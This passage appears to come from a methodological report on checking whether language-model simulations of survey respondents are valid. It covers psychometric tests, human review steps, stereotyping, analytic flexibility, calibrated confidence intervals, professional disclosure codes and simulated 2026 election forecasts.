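*Plausible but Not Valid* applies them to 68 questions about work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change in the workplace. Each model answered as 100 of the 263 employees, given 11 facts about each person but none of their answers. On an overall similarity score from 0 to 1, the best model, MiniMax M3, reached 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces answer shares and correlations, scored 0.82 when fitted to the other 163 employees. It has no information about what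 the questions mean.

Reliability is the most familiar of the checks. For a scale of *K* questions with equal spread and an average correlation *r* between them, Cronbach's alpha is

α = *K* × *r* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*).

Six questions have an alpha of 0.72 if their average correlation is 0.3, and 0.90 if it is 0.6. A simulated alpha well above the published human value suggests that the simulated respondents are too consistent, even though researchers usually welcome a high alpha. A simulation should therefore pass only if its alpha is close to the human one. Simulated alphas were higher than the human ones in 79% of cases, but typically by only 0.05. On the scale for attitudes to change, every model's alpha was within 0.08 of the human value. Passing the reliability test is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, since nearly all simulations pass.

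A sharper test checks whether the simulated answers keep different attitudes separate. The reviewer divides the average correlation between questions from two different scales by the average correlation within the scales. If questions correlate at 0.5 within each scale and at 0.45 across them, the ratio is 0.9, which is above the usual limit of 0.85, and the two scales hardly measure different things. The simulated answers exceeded this limit for 67% of the pairs of subscales, but real employees' answers also exceeded it for 33%, so a few failures may be due to the questionnaire.

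Simulations that output probabilities may reproduce relationships between questions less accurately, even though they leave no categories empty. *Probable but Not Valid* covers 14 models that return a probability for every point of the scale. Their average distributions were much closer to the human ones than their rounded answers were, but 33 of 47 ordinary language models reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any of those 14.

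Factor analysis goes further and looks for the groups of questions that people answer alike. It gives each question a loading, which is the strength of its connection to an underlying factor such as enthusiasm for work. Tucker's φ compares the human loadings *a* with the simulated loadings *b*:

φ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²).

A φ of 1 means the human and simulated loadings have the same pattern, but φ can also be high when the patterns differ. For example, human loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and simulated loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 give a φ of 0.98, although the simulation has the strongest and weakest questions wrong. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the questions 500 times and counted a model as passing only if its φ was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled values.

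| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest φ, but most of that value would have appeared by chance. For work performance, the seven models that didn't pass had no usable factor solution. MiniMax M3, the best model overall, did no better than chance on engagement with change. Even a correct pattern of loadings wouldn't show whether the averages and the spread are right.

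Some respondents agree with almost anything, and a scale that contains opposite statements can measure this tendency. A consistent respondent might give a 4 to "I enjoy new ways of working" and a 2 to "New ways of working annoy me", for an average of 3, while someone who gives both a 4 averages 4 and leans towards agreeing. The models agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average, though the most agreeable model, Nova 2 Lite, was 1.26 standard deviations above the human level. The models differed from people more in their use of the scale. Their share of answers at the two ends was 22 percentage points too low and their share at the midpoint was 17 percentage points too high, so a model can pass the test for agreement even when its answers have too little spread.

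A last check is to look for relationships that ought to be absent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven chains in which one attitude might influence a second and, through it, a third. None of these indirect effects was significant in the answers of 263 employees, but four were significant in the combined answers of all the models. That comparison is unfair because the models' combined sample had thousands of simulated respondents, enough to make even a tiny effect significant. But the typical single model, with only 100 simulated respondents, still produced two significant effects.

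## What human reviewers should check and what they cannot see

After the computed tests, reviewers manually inspect the prompts, the simulated answers and the test results to decide whether the scores are good enough to use. They can catch mistakes that no formula tests for, such as a question that makes sense only to its author. They are much worse at judging how a population would answer, so a review needs fixed steps and rules that don't depend on their impressions.

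### Five steps, each with a decision

The review starts with what the scores will be used for. A company picking the best three of ten product ideas can accept averages that are all half a point too high, because the ranking stays the same, but a company that wants to know how many customers are unhappy can't accept that error. According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), institutions have no shared standard for what counts as "representative enough", so reviewers have to set a tolerance themselves. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), recommends choosing the measures and acceptable thresholds before using an AI tool. If nobody can name an error that would be too large, the review should stop here, because no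 later finding could count against the simulation.

In the second step, reviewers compare the simulated questionnaire with the human one. They check that the wording and answer options are the same, including "don't know", and that the same skip rules decide who gets each question. They also check that the personas and the human benchmark describe the same population. Small differences can matter a great deal, as Kim and Cho's reworded question about short videos showed. Reviewers should have any mismatch corrected and the simulation rerun before they look at the scores.

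Reviewers then read a random sample of raw answers, with any reasons the model gave. Rothschild and colleagues suggest looking for unusually many refusals, answer options that don't exist, contradictory combinations and irrelevant commentary. Other warning signs are stereotypes, phrases that recur across personas and answers that conflict with a persona's facts. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one example. If it affects 1%, the sample will include no examples more than half the time. Reviewers should read extra answers from small groups, since a random sample of 60 will contain only about three from a group that accounts for 5% of all answers.

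An answer can contradict a stereotype without contradicting the persona. If a persona has no children, an answer describing her son's school is an error. But some conservatives do favour more immigration, and reviewers who mark such answers as errors make the sample more stereotyped. Models already have difficulty simulating these people. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which models answered less consistently when a persona's opinion didn't fit its profile.

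Reviewers also shouldn't delete odd answers one by one. If they removed every simulated 2 from the five-point item, the mean would rise from 3.25 to 3.39, further from the human 3.15, and the spread would shrink again. Correcting the prompt and regenerating the whole sample is better. A second language model can help flag suspicious answers, but Rothschild and colleagues advise against relying on it alone, partly because models tend to prefer text written by models.

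The fourth step is to examine the calibration record, which should give the source and date of the human data, the questions used for fitting, and the errors on held-out items, overall and for each group. The group results are essential because a correction can improve the average while making the estimates for some groups worse, as Kambhatla and colleagues found for several world regions. In *Code in Action*, Courtright applies the ethics code of the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, and raises the question of consent. People who answered an earlier survey may not have expected their answers to be used to build a simulation. If the record contains no held-out results, the scores may suggest questions to ask people, but they can't replace people's answers.

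Finally, the reviewers approve the scores for the stated purpose, restrict them to a narrower one, or stop. The option to restrict is important because the same simulated scores may be adequate for one use and useless for another. Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the core uses of AI they examined, particularly when they are used for anything other than clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work and exploration. They also want researchers to state who is responsible for oversight.

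### A review of the five-point item

Suppose a chain of repair shops wants to use simulated answers to the survey statement "The service was worth its price". In 2024 it surveyed 400 customers on ten similar statements. The developers used six to improve the prompt and held out the other four.

| Step | What the reviewers find | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The chain wants the average score to within 0.2 points. It also wants the share of fives to within 5 percentage points, to plan a loyalty card. | Judge the two uses separately |
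| Instrument | The personas represent all adults, but the question is meant for recent customers. | Correct the personas and rerun |
| Raw answers | The new average is 3.25, with no 1s or 5s. Of 60 reasons, 41 call the price "fair for what you get". A persona who has complained twice about overcharging gives a 4. | Continue, but treat the spread as doubtful |
| Calibration record | On the held-out statements, the average is off by at most 0.15 points. The simulation has no fives, though 12% to 17% of customers gave one. For customers over 65, the new prompt raised the error in the average from 0.2 to 0.4 points. | Reject the share of fives and any results for over-65s |
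| Outcome | The overall average meets the tolerance on similar statements. | Approve the overall average only |

The reviewers don't know that the human average is 3.15 or that 15% of people would give a five, but these figures show that both decisions were right. The decisions depended on the held-out statements. The reviewers could tell from reading the answers that extreme scores were missing, but not how many people would give them.

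The chain would have to survey about 200 customers to measure a share of about 15% to within 5 percentage points, since 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.05. The same 200 answers would give the average score to within about 0.16 points on the survey scale, so the chain would no longer need the simulated average.

### Text that passes for human

Some researchers have asked participants to tell simulated text from human text and cited participants' failure to do so as evidence that a simulation is valid. Hullman and colleagues describe several such tests, including one in the original silicon-sampling study by Argyle and colleagues.

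This evidence is weak because readers judge individual answers, while many of the worst errors are in the shares. Every simulated answer to the five-point item is a 2, 3 or 4, and plenty of people give those answers too. Suppose a judge sees a single score that is equally likely to come from a person or from the simulation. The best strategy is to guess "person" for a 1, 2 or 5 and "simulation" for a 3 or 4. It is right

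½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.90 = 67.5%

of the time. In general, the highest possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance. Even a judge who knew both distributions exactly would therefore be wrong about a third of the time. A reader who knows neither can only guess, even though this simulation has two empty categories.

Small tests are even less informative. If readers classify 26 of 50 texts correctly, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 38% to 66%, which barely excludes the perfect judge's performance. A useful simulation can also fail the test, because readers might recognise the simulated texts by their flawless spelling even if all the scores were right.

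Reading many answers together works better. The probability that 20 real answers to this item include no 1s or 5s is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A reviewer who knows that people normally use the ends of such scales would have good reason to suspect a set of 20 simulated answers with no 1s or 5s.

Experts may also judge whether results look right, which researchers call face validity. This catches absurd results, but Porter argues that plausible but wrong answers are the greater danger. Experts base their expectations largely on past surveys, which the model may also have been trained on. If opinion has since changed, the simulation can produce the same outdated figure that the expert expects.

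### Answers as outsiders imagine them

Plausibility is a particularly poor guide when reviewers judge simulated answers from a group they don't belong to. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared simulated members of a group with real members and with outsiders imitating them. The study involved 3,200 people in the United States, 16 identities based on race, gender, age or disability, and four models, including GPT-4. Each model answered open questions 100 times for each identity.

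The researchers measured similarity in six ways, based on the answers' wording, meaning and expressed positions. The table shows how often, across all models and measures, a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

| Identity in the prompt | Question about life as a member of the group | Two questions where identity is relevant, such as immigration |
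| --- | --- | --- |
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the questions in the last column, the models also resembled outsiders in about half of the comparisons for women (26 of 48) and for Generation Z (27 of 48). The effect did not appear when the task was to label texts, for example as toxic. The counts don't show how large the differences were, and the comparisons aren't independent because the six measures describe the same answers.

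Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from people outside it. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind reader might wonder why an opinion on immigration should be about eyesight, but a sighted reviewer might find the answer thoughtful.

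When a simulated answer reflects how outsiders see a group, a reviewer from outside the group may approve it only because they share that view. A review team can check for this by mixing in real answers from group members and hiding which are which. If reviewers call 90% of the simulated answers typical of the group but only 70% of the real ones, they are favoring answers that fit the stereotype.

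Reviewers from the simulated group can spot unrealistic details in the texts that others miss. But one woman can't know what share of women would agree with a statement, and a few reviewers can't represent all the differences within a group. Their review is useful for judging the texts, but checking the shares still requires survey data.

The models date from 2023, so the counts may not apply to current ones. Wang and colleagues found a partial remedy. Giving the persona a name associated with a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real members of that group.

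### Why a stated reason may not explain the score

Simulated respondents can also explain their answers, and some researchers treat sensible explanations as evidence that a simulation is valid. Hullman and colleagues mention a study of trust games in which researchers checked whether the models' reasons fitted their decisions.

A language model produces a reason, like all its output, by continuing the text that precedes it. If the score comes first, the reason can't have caused it, and the model could have justified a different score just as fluently. If the reason comes first, it can influence the score but still leave out something important. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written reasoning failed to mention parts of the prompt that systematically affected their answers. Asking for reasons first can also make the scores less accurate, as in the noodle study.

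Reviewers can test the reason a persona gives for its score by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a persona rates the repair service 2 because "money is tight". The reviewers raise the persona's income, leave everything else the same and repeat the question several times. If the score stays at 2, income probably wasn't decisive. If the score changes when they only reverse the order of the options, the stated reason omits something that affects the score.

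People's explanations of their own answers are also unreliable, but researchers have had years to learn how they go wrong. Reviewers can still use simulated reasons to find misunderstandings. If a persona praises a friendly waiter when the question is about car repairs, the prompt needs work, whether or not that reason affected the score.

### Settings that reviewers never see

A reviewer usually sees one version of a simulation, though its developer may have tried dozens. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) measured how much the choice of version matters by simulating 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The 252 versions differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic detail in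 the prompt, and how many questions the model received at once. Researchers could defend most or all of these choices.

The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. With GPT-3.5, detailed demographics and one question per prompt, it was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. A developer who tried all four temperatures could report a positive correlation, a negative one or none by choosing which result to use.

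Chance explains part of the range. A correlation among 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1, so the correlations from the 232 versions with usable results would have ranged from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 even if the underlying correlation were the same in all of them. The observed range is about twice as wide. The human correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45, so it is a poor standard for picking the best version.

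Cummins then reran part of Argyle and colleagues' original study with 66 versions and 500 of the human respondents to test whether simulated answers reproduce the pattern of associations between characteristics such as party, church attendance and vote. In the original study, the human and simulated associations had a correlation of 0.72. Among the 53 new versions with enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best version used GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information and a temperature of 1.5. Similar settings had ranked only at the 27th percentile for predicting the relationship between the two questionnaires, so success in one study is little help in choosing settings for another.

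Cummins recommends that researchers state the purpose, the human benchmark and the rule for passing before they generate anything, and ideally register them publicly. They should also list the reasonable settings in advance and report the results for all of them. Otherwise, researchers who try many versions are likely to find one that passes by chance. If 20 worthless versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

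Cummins advises researchers who want the best version to choose it on one part of the human data and test it on the rest. With the 85 people, the version that came within 0.003 of the human correlation in one half missed it by 0.38 in the other. With the 500 respondents, the chosen version's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Reviewers should therefore ask for a dated list of every version the developers tried, because the final answers don't show which ones were discarded.

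### What professional bodies require

Professional rules mostly concern what researchers must tell clients and the public, and leave the required accuracy open. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, has the most specific requirements:

- Researchers must identify AI-generated cases as such and may not call them participants.
- They should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI.
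- They must report the number of human responses and explain how they generated the artificial ones.
- They must state what the AI did and at which steps researchers validated its output, or say that this information is unavailable.
- They must acknowledge the limitations of the AI tools.

The new requirements listed in AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) include an explanation of how researchers created artificial samples. *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the checklist for AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, includes the same requirement.

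ICC/ESOMAR (2025), a joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR, is mandatory for ESOMAR's members. They must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and state the extent of human oversight. They must also explain how well the research represents its target group and, on request, let clients arrange independent checks of data quality. When findings are published, researchers and clients must disclose synthetic data that played a "significant role", a phrase that leaves room for argument. Courtright advises researchers to say whether findings come from people, simulations or both, and not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation.

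Clear labels let others apply stricter rules. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the poll aggregator excludes simulated results. Pew doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

A disclosure that people reviewed a simulation doesn't show how good the review was. Rothschild and colleagues provide a sample statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses. It says that researchers reviewed the model's specifications and the distribution of its answers, links to earlier validation work, and warns that such responses can't have a margin of error. Researchers could truthfully write the same statement after a ten-minute review. The statement also omits the number of human respondents, which the task force requires researchers to disclose.

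The task force's optional disclosures are more useful to another reviewer. They include the model version, dates of use, prompts, settings, known biases and any fine-tuning. Vendors often keep some of these details secret, in which case researchers should say which ones they don't know.

For the repair chain, a helpful statement would also include the fact that no customers answered this question, along with the test results from four similar questions. On those, the simulated average was off by at most 0.15 points, but the simulation produced no top scores, while 12% to 17% of customers gave one. A manager who read this would know not to use the simulation to plan a loyalty card.

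## What can be known when the target distribution is unknown

The repair chain's reviewers had to judge the simulated scores for a new question by how well the simulation had done on old questions with known answers. Anyone who uses simulated scores without asking people makes the same inference.

### Two towns and one simulation

Suppose two towns have the same mix of ages, incomes and party loyalties, and their residents gave the same answers to all 50 questions in last year's survey. A bus company wants to know how many people in each town would use a night bus. In one town 30% would, but in the other 60% would because its largest factory has just started a night shift.

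The company simulates both towns. The personas are the same and so are the 50 calibration items, which means that any correction learned from them is the same too. The estimate for the new question must therefore be identical for both towns. If the true shares are *p* and *p*′ and the estimate is *q*, then

|*q* − *p*| + |*q* − *p*′| ≥ |*p* − *p*′|,

so the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference between the towns, or 15 points. The inequality also holds for total variation distance, and so for whole score distributions. More calibration items won't help as long as the towns answer them alike. A better model will help only if its prompt or its training text contains something that distinguishes the towns, such as a news report about the factory.

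The two populations can also be the same country at two times. In the Korean survey that Kim and Cho used, the share of people who had used generative AI rose by 18 points within a year, so a simulation that gives the same figure for both years is off by at least 9 points in one of them.

A survey of the second town would reflect the night shift because its workers would be among the respondents. Simulated scores don't come from members of the population, so their accuracy depends on the assumption that errors on the new question are about as large as errors on questions with known answers. This assumption can fail badly, as with the transport map that matched one invented item perfectly but barely improved the next.

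Every prediction from past experience assumes that new cases will resemble past ones. People rightly trust a thermometer in a room where nobody has tested it, because they know how thermometers work and so have a fair idea of when one will fail. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models' errors. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan mention an early model that could reliably calculate (9/5)*x* + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)*x* + 31. A teacher would expect a pupil who could do the first calculation to manage the second. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but success on one survey question is still a poor guide to which other questions a model will get right.

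### When uncorrected answers would be enough

Ludwig and colleagues set out two conditions under which a researcher could use a model's answers as they are.

The first condition is that the test questions don't overlap with the model's training data in a way that makes its error look too small. Suppose the training data contain half of all survey questions on a subject, but 90% of the questions in well-known published polls, and a researcher takes the test questions from those polls. The model may have memorised the results, which would make its error on the test smaller than its error on a question that nobody has asked before. The bias depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the researcher draws the test questions at random from all the questions of interest, the ratio is 1 and the bias disappears, even if the model has memorised some of them.

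Ludwig and colleagues looked for such overlap in 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress. Given only the description, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill had passed the House in 91.2% of cases. They treat this as a sign that the model had seen the bills, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right in 92.6% of cases. In a much more convincing test, they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330. With financial headlines, the same instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Telling a model to forget last year's polls therefore can't be relied on to stop it from using them.

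A cleaner test uses surveys completed after the model's release, or unpublished results. Few researchers have done this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects, and only one of the studies used new scenarios.

The second condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. For an average score, the errors must cancel out across the population. For a comparison between two groups, the average error must be the same in both. A simulation can meet the condition for one of these quantities but not the other, so no single certification can cover all purposes.

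The condition can fail even when errors are small, as in the simulation that was 90% accurate but doubled the gap between two groups. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe for every possible question and analysis only if it reproduces the human answers exactly. This is far stricter than any single study requires, but a researcher without human answers can't tell whether a particular study needs less.

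One apparent way out is to ask several models, or one model in several wordings, and hope that their errors average out. This works only if the errors are unrelated. If each of *M* models has a typical error of *σ* and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*).

If each model has a typical error of 10 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the error to 8.2 points, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 7.7. Ludwig and colleagues expect substantial correlation because models are trained on much of the same text, so five models that agree may have made the same mistake.

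### Resemblance and guarantees

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of justifying the use of simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in one setting and conclude that they can stand in for human answers in a related one. In statistical calibration, researchers collect human answers for the study itself and use them to correct the estimate, as in rectification. Heuristic validation depends on how the model behaves on a new task, which the researcher can't control, whereas the assumptions of statistical calibration mainly concern how the researcher chose the participants.

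The claims people make on heuristic grounds vary widely in scope. Some only extend a result to the same game with a different number of rounds. Hullman and colleagues quote a much broader claim, that one model can predict human behaviour in any experiment someone can describe in words.

Cui and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A researcher who counted only the successful replications would have missed the second result and called the simulation a success. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence of a significant human one, because it would be about as likely whether or not the human effect was significant.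 However, the figures are maximums across models, and some of the effects missing among people may be real but too small for the original studies to detect.

Hullman and colleagues argue that heuristic validation is good enough for deciding what to study next, because a later study of people will expose the mistakes. It can't confirm a result, so a researcher who has no human answers to the new question has no statistical guarantee unless a guarantee can carry over from other questions.

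### How many simulated answers to count

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a method that provides such a guarantee. It uses questions with known answers to determine how much uncertainty to attach to an estimate from the simulation, but it doesn't improve the simulated answers.

In the example, 40% of people would give a certain answer, but the simulation produces it 60% of the time. The table shows the ordinary 95% confidence interval when the simulated share is exactly 60%.

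| Simulated answers counted | Interval | Contains the true 40%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 17% to 100% | Yes |
| 20 | 39% to 81% | Yes |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | No |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | No |

Counting very few answers gives an interval too wide to be useful, while counting many gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. The best choice depends on the size of the model's error, which the researcher doesn't know for the new question but can measure on others:

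1. Collect similar questions that people have already answered, and simulate many answers to each.
2. For each question, calculate an interval from the first simulated answer, the first two, the first three and so on.
3. At each number of answers, count how many of the intervals miss the human result.
4. For a 95% interval, find the largest number at which no more than 2.5% of the intervals miss, provided that the same is true of every smaller number.
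5. Simulate that many answers to the new question and calculate the interval from them.

The limit in step 4 is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human results are only estimates. When an interval misses the true share, the human survey result falls on the far side of the true share from the interval about half the time, and the interval then misses that result too. The rest of the time, the interval may contain the survey result, so the researcher may see only half of the real misses.

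The intervals also have to be wider than usual, because an ordinary interval from a biased simulation is centred in the wrong place and never reaches 95% coverage, however few answers it uses. In their experiments, Huang, Wu and Wang doubled the variance used to calculate the intervals, so two simulated answers count as one.

They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew's panel and 412 maths questions for schoolchildren. For a 95% interval, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on the opinion questions, the most of any model. That is a small sample for a national survey. With 58 randomly chosen people, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 13 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo came third, ahead of the much newer GPT-5 mini. On the maths questions, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. Stronger models now exist, so these figures may be out of date, but anyone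 can repeat the calculation for a new model.

The intervals contained the human results about as often as intended. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, especially with few calibration items. With *m* of them, the chance that a nominal 95% interval contains the truth is at least about

0.95 − √(2/*m*).

The worst-case coverage is 86% with the 231 questions used in each round of the opinion test, and 50% with the repair chain's ten statements, which is too low to be much use. Actual coverage may be much better. But with fewer than 40 questions, the rule in step 4 doesn't allow a single miss, so one unusual question can determine the result.

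### What "similar" has to mean

The guarantee requires the new question and the calibration items to be independent random draws from the same collection of possible questions. Questions on the same subject may not meet this requirement. The chain chose the ten old statements about service and price because they mattered in 2024, and it is asking the new one because something has changed, so they were not drawn in the same way even if they look similar.

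Huang, Wu and Wang met this requirement automatically in their tests because they divided each set of questions at random into one part for choosing the number of answers and another for testing it. Their good results therefore show that the method works when its assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds for a question written next year.

A researcher can make this assumption hold by randomly choosing which questions people answer. For example, a company with 100 new questions can put a random 60 to people and use only simulated answers for the other 40. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar design by Manning and Horton (2025), who defined a large set of experimental scenarios in advance and collected human answers for a random selection. Because the selection is random, memorised results don't bias the test.

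Random selection also weakens the argument about the two towns. The simulation could still do well on every question people answered and badly on the rest, but random selection makes that unlikely. If the simulation is badly wrong on 10% of a large set of questions, the probability that a random sample of 40 misses all of the bad ones is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. This calculation doesn't apply to the company's list of past questions, because they were picked by hand.

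Even when a coverage guarantee holds, it is an average over questions. Suppose 90 of 100 new questions are about familiar services and ten are about a new subscription. If the intervals are right for all 90 but for only five of the other ten, coverage is 95% overall and 50% for the subscription. Someone who cares about only one question can't tell from the 95% whether it belongs to a group with high or low coverage.

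### Matching totals without any respondents

Most developers don't calculate such intervals. They compare a simulated panel with published survey totals and treat a close match as evidence that the simulated respondents behave like people. Doudkin tested whether a match can support that conclusion. The paper discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, but this is little reason to doubt its main result, which counts against the industry's usual way of validating its products.

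The main tests used three questions that let people tick several options: which media Americans use, what had happened in their lives in the past year, and which issues matter most in Germany. Up to 500 personas, each with only four demographic characteristics, answered in two formats, choosing a set of options in one and giving a probability for every option in the other.

For the two US questions, using probabilities reduced the average error in all eight comparisons, by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. On the German question, two models initially did worse because their percentages added up to far too much, but scaling each persona's percentages to the permitted total led to improvements of 12.8 and 9.8 points. Better totals don't mean more realistic respondents, however, because a real respondent has to choose an answer, and a persona that gives four options 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% may still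 choose the first one every time.

Doudkin then left out the respondents and asked the same models what share of the population would tick each option. The table shows the average error over nine model-question pairs.

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Personas choosing sets of options | 12.39 |
| One question about the population, no personas | 6.27 |
| Personas giving probabilities, scaled where necessary | 5.34 |

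Asking the question without personas beat the panels of chosen sets in all nine pairs, and asking it once instead of up to 20 times worked almost as well (6.45). It also beat the personas' probabilities in five of the nine pairs but not on average, so direct estimation is not always the best method. But because a model can match published totals without simulating anyone, a match can't show that a panel's simulated respondents resemble real ones.

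Published totals are also a weak test because the model may have read them. Doudkin therefore used the raw data behind the question on life events to calculate results for three narrow demographic groups that no published table contains. Repeating the national table for each group gave an average error of 7.00 points. Asking the model the question without personas gave 7.47, and the simulated panels gave 7.65, even when Doudkin counted the better of the two formats in each case. Both did worse than the national table, which a test on national totals cannot show because the national table is the right answer there.

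With only three groups and two models, such small differences could easily reverse. In an analysis of 30 more groups from the same survey, the simulated probabilities reproduced much of the pattern of which groups were above or below average on each option, but the overall level was off by about 4.5 points. A constant error like this is easy to correct if some groups' real answers are available. The table shows the average error on the remaining groups, in percentage points.

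| Groups with known answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | National table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.08 | 5.09 | 4.85 |
| 1 | 5.62 | 3.52 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 2.90 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 4.42 | 2.77 | 4.87 |

Transfer from some groups to others on the same question works reasonably well here. Panels that chose sets of options never beat the national table, even with ten known groups. The commercial interest matters for this result, and Doudkin is careful with it. The analysis came after the first results, the selection of groups may have exaggerated the pattern, and a survey statistician with ten groups' answers would use a better method than copying the national table. Transfer also requires human answers to the question that the simulation is meant to answer.

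### Two simulations of the 2026 midterms

Simulating an election before it happens tests a language model on a result it can't have memorized. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. For each state, the company drew 1,000 personas from a detailed model of the electorate, adjusted to the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with that day's polling averages.

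| | Simulation | Polling averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight benefits from this result because it sells surveys of people, and the comparison uses preliminary returns. The polls' lead is also modest. Removing the average lean from both leaves typical errors of 6.0 and 5.1 points, and a difference of one correct winner in 14 races means little. On the other hand, the simulation relied heavily on real data, and it still leaned almost 6 points too far towards the Republicans even though its electorate had matched the results from two years earlier, in 2024.

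The simulated respondents reproduced the direction of most differences between groups but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A model can't infer much about these people's votes from a party label or a past vote.

A simulation of the House elections erred the other way. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas invented biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. They used a statistical model to turn the answers into national and district estimates. The added material moved the result towards the Democrats compared with purely demographic personas, which was the direction the polls suggested. But the estimated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

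The 10-point gap is measured against polls, not the election result, so part of it may be polling error. Even so, the two studies show why a researcher can't reuse a correction from someone else's simulation. Shifting the House estimate towards the Democrats to offset the lean that Verasight found would have moved it further from the polls.

### Forecasts and measurements

The vote count after an election shows how large the errors in the polls were, but most survey questions never have such a count to check against. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes between forecasts, which predict a quantity that will exist later, and measurements, which are supposed to capture something that exists now. The number of ballots for a candidate is a definite quantity. The percentage of people who would vote for that candidate today is much less definite, and the percentage who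 trust the government is less definite still.

Some experts predict elections from economic growth and the president's popularity, and nobody objects that they haven't interviewed voters. By this standard, a simulation is acceptable if its forecasts are accurate. Recht thinks language models are excellent at prediction and cites new work in which they predicted the results of randomised trials surprisingly well. The results of the Senate test, published three weeks later, are less encouraging.

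A track record takes time to build. If 20 forecasts made in advance have all stayed within the agreed tolerance, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). Lowering that figure to 5% takes 59 successes in a row, and it applies to the next question only if that question is of the same kind as the previous ones. A company can start such a record by simulating questions whose answers can be checked against later events, such as how many customers will buy a new product. No later event will show whether a simulated answer to "How much do you trust this brand?" was right.

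For attitudes, the only benchmark is another survey, which has errors of its own. Recht asks which one to believe when a simulation and a survey disagree, as they did in Pew's study. The case of the towns suggests believing the survey. Even with a biased sample or a badly worded question, a survey's results change when the population's answers change, whereas simulated results change only if someone changes the model or the prompt.

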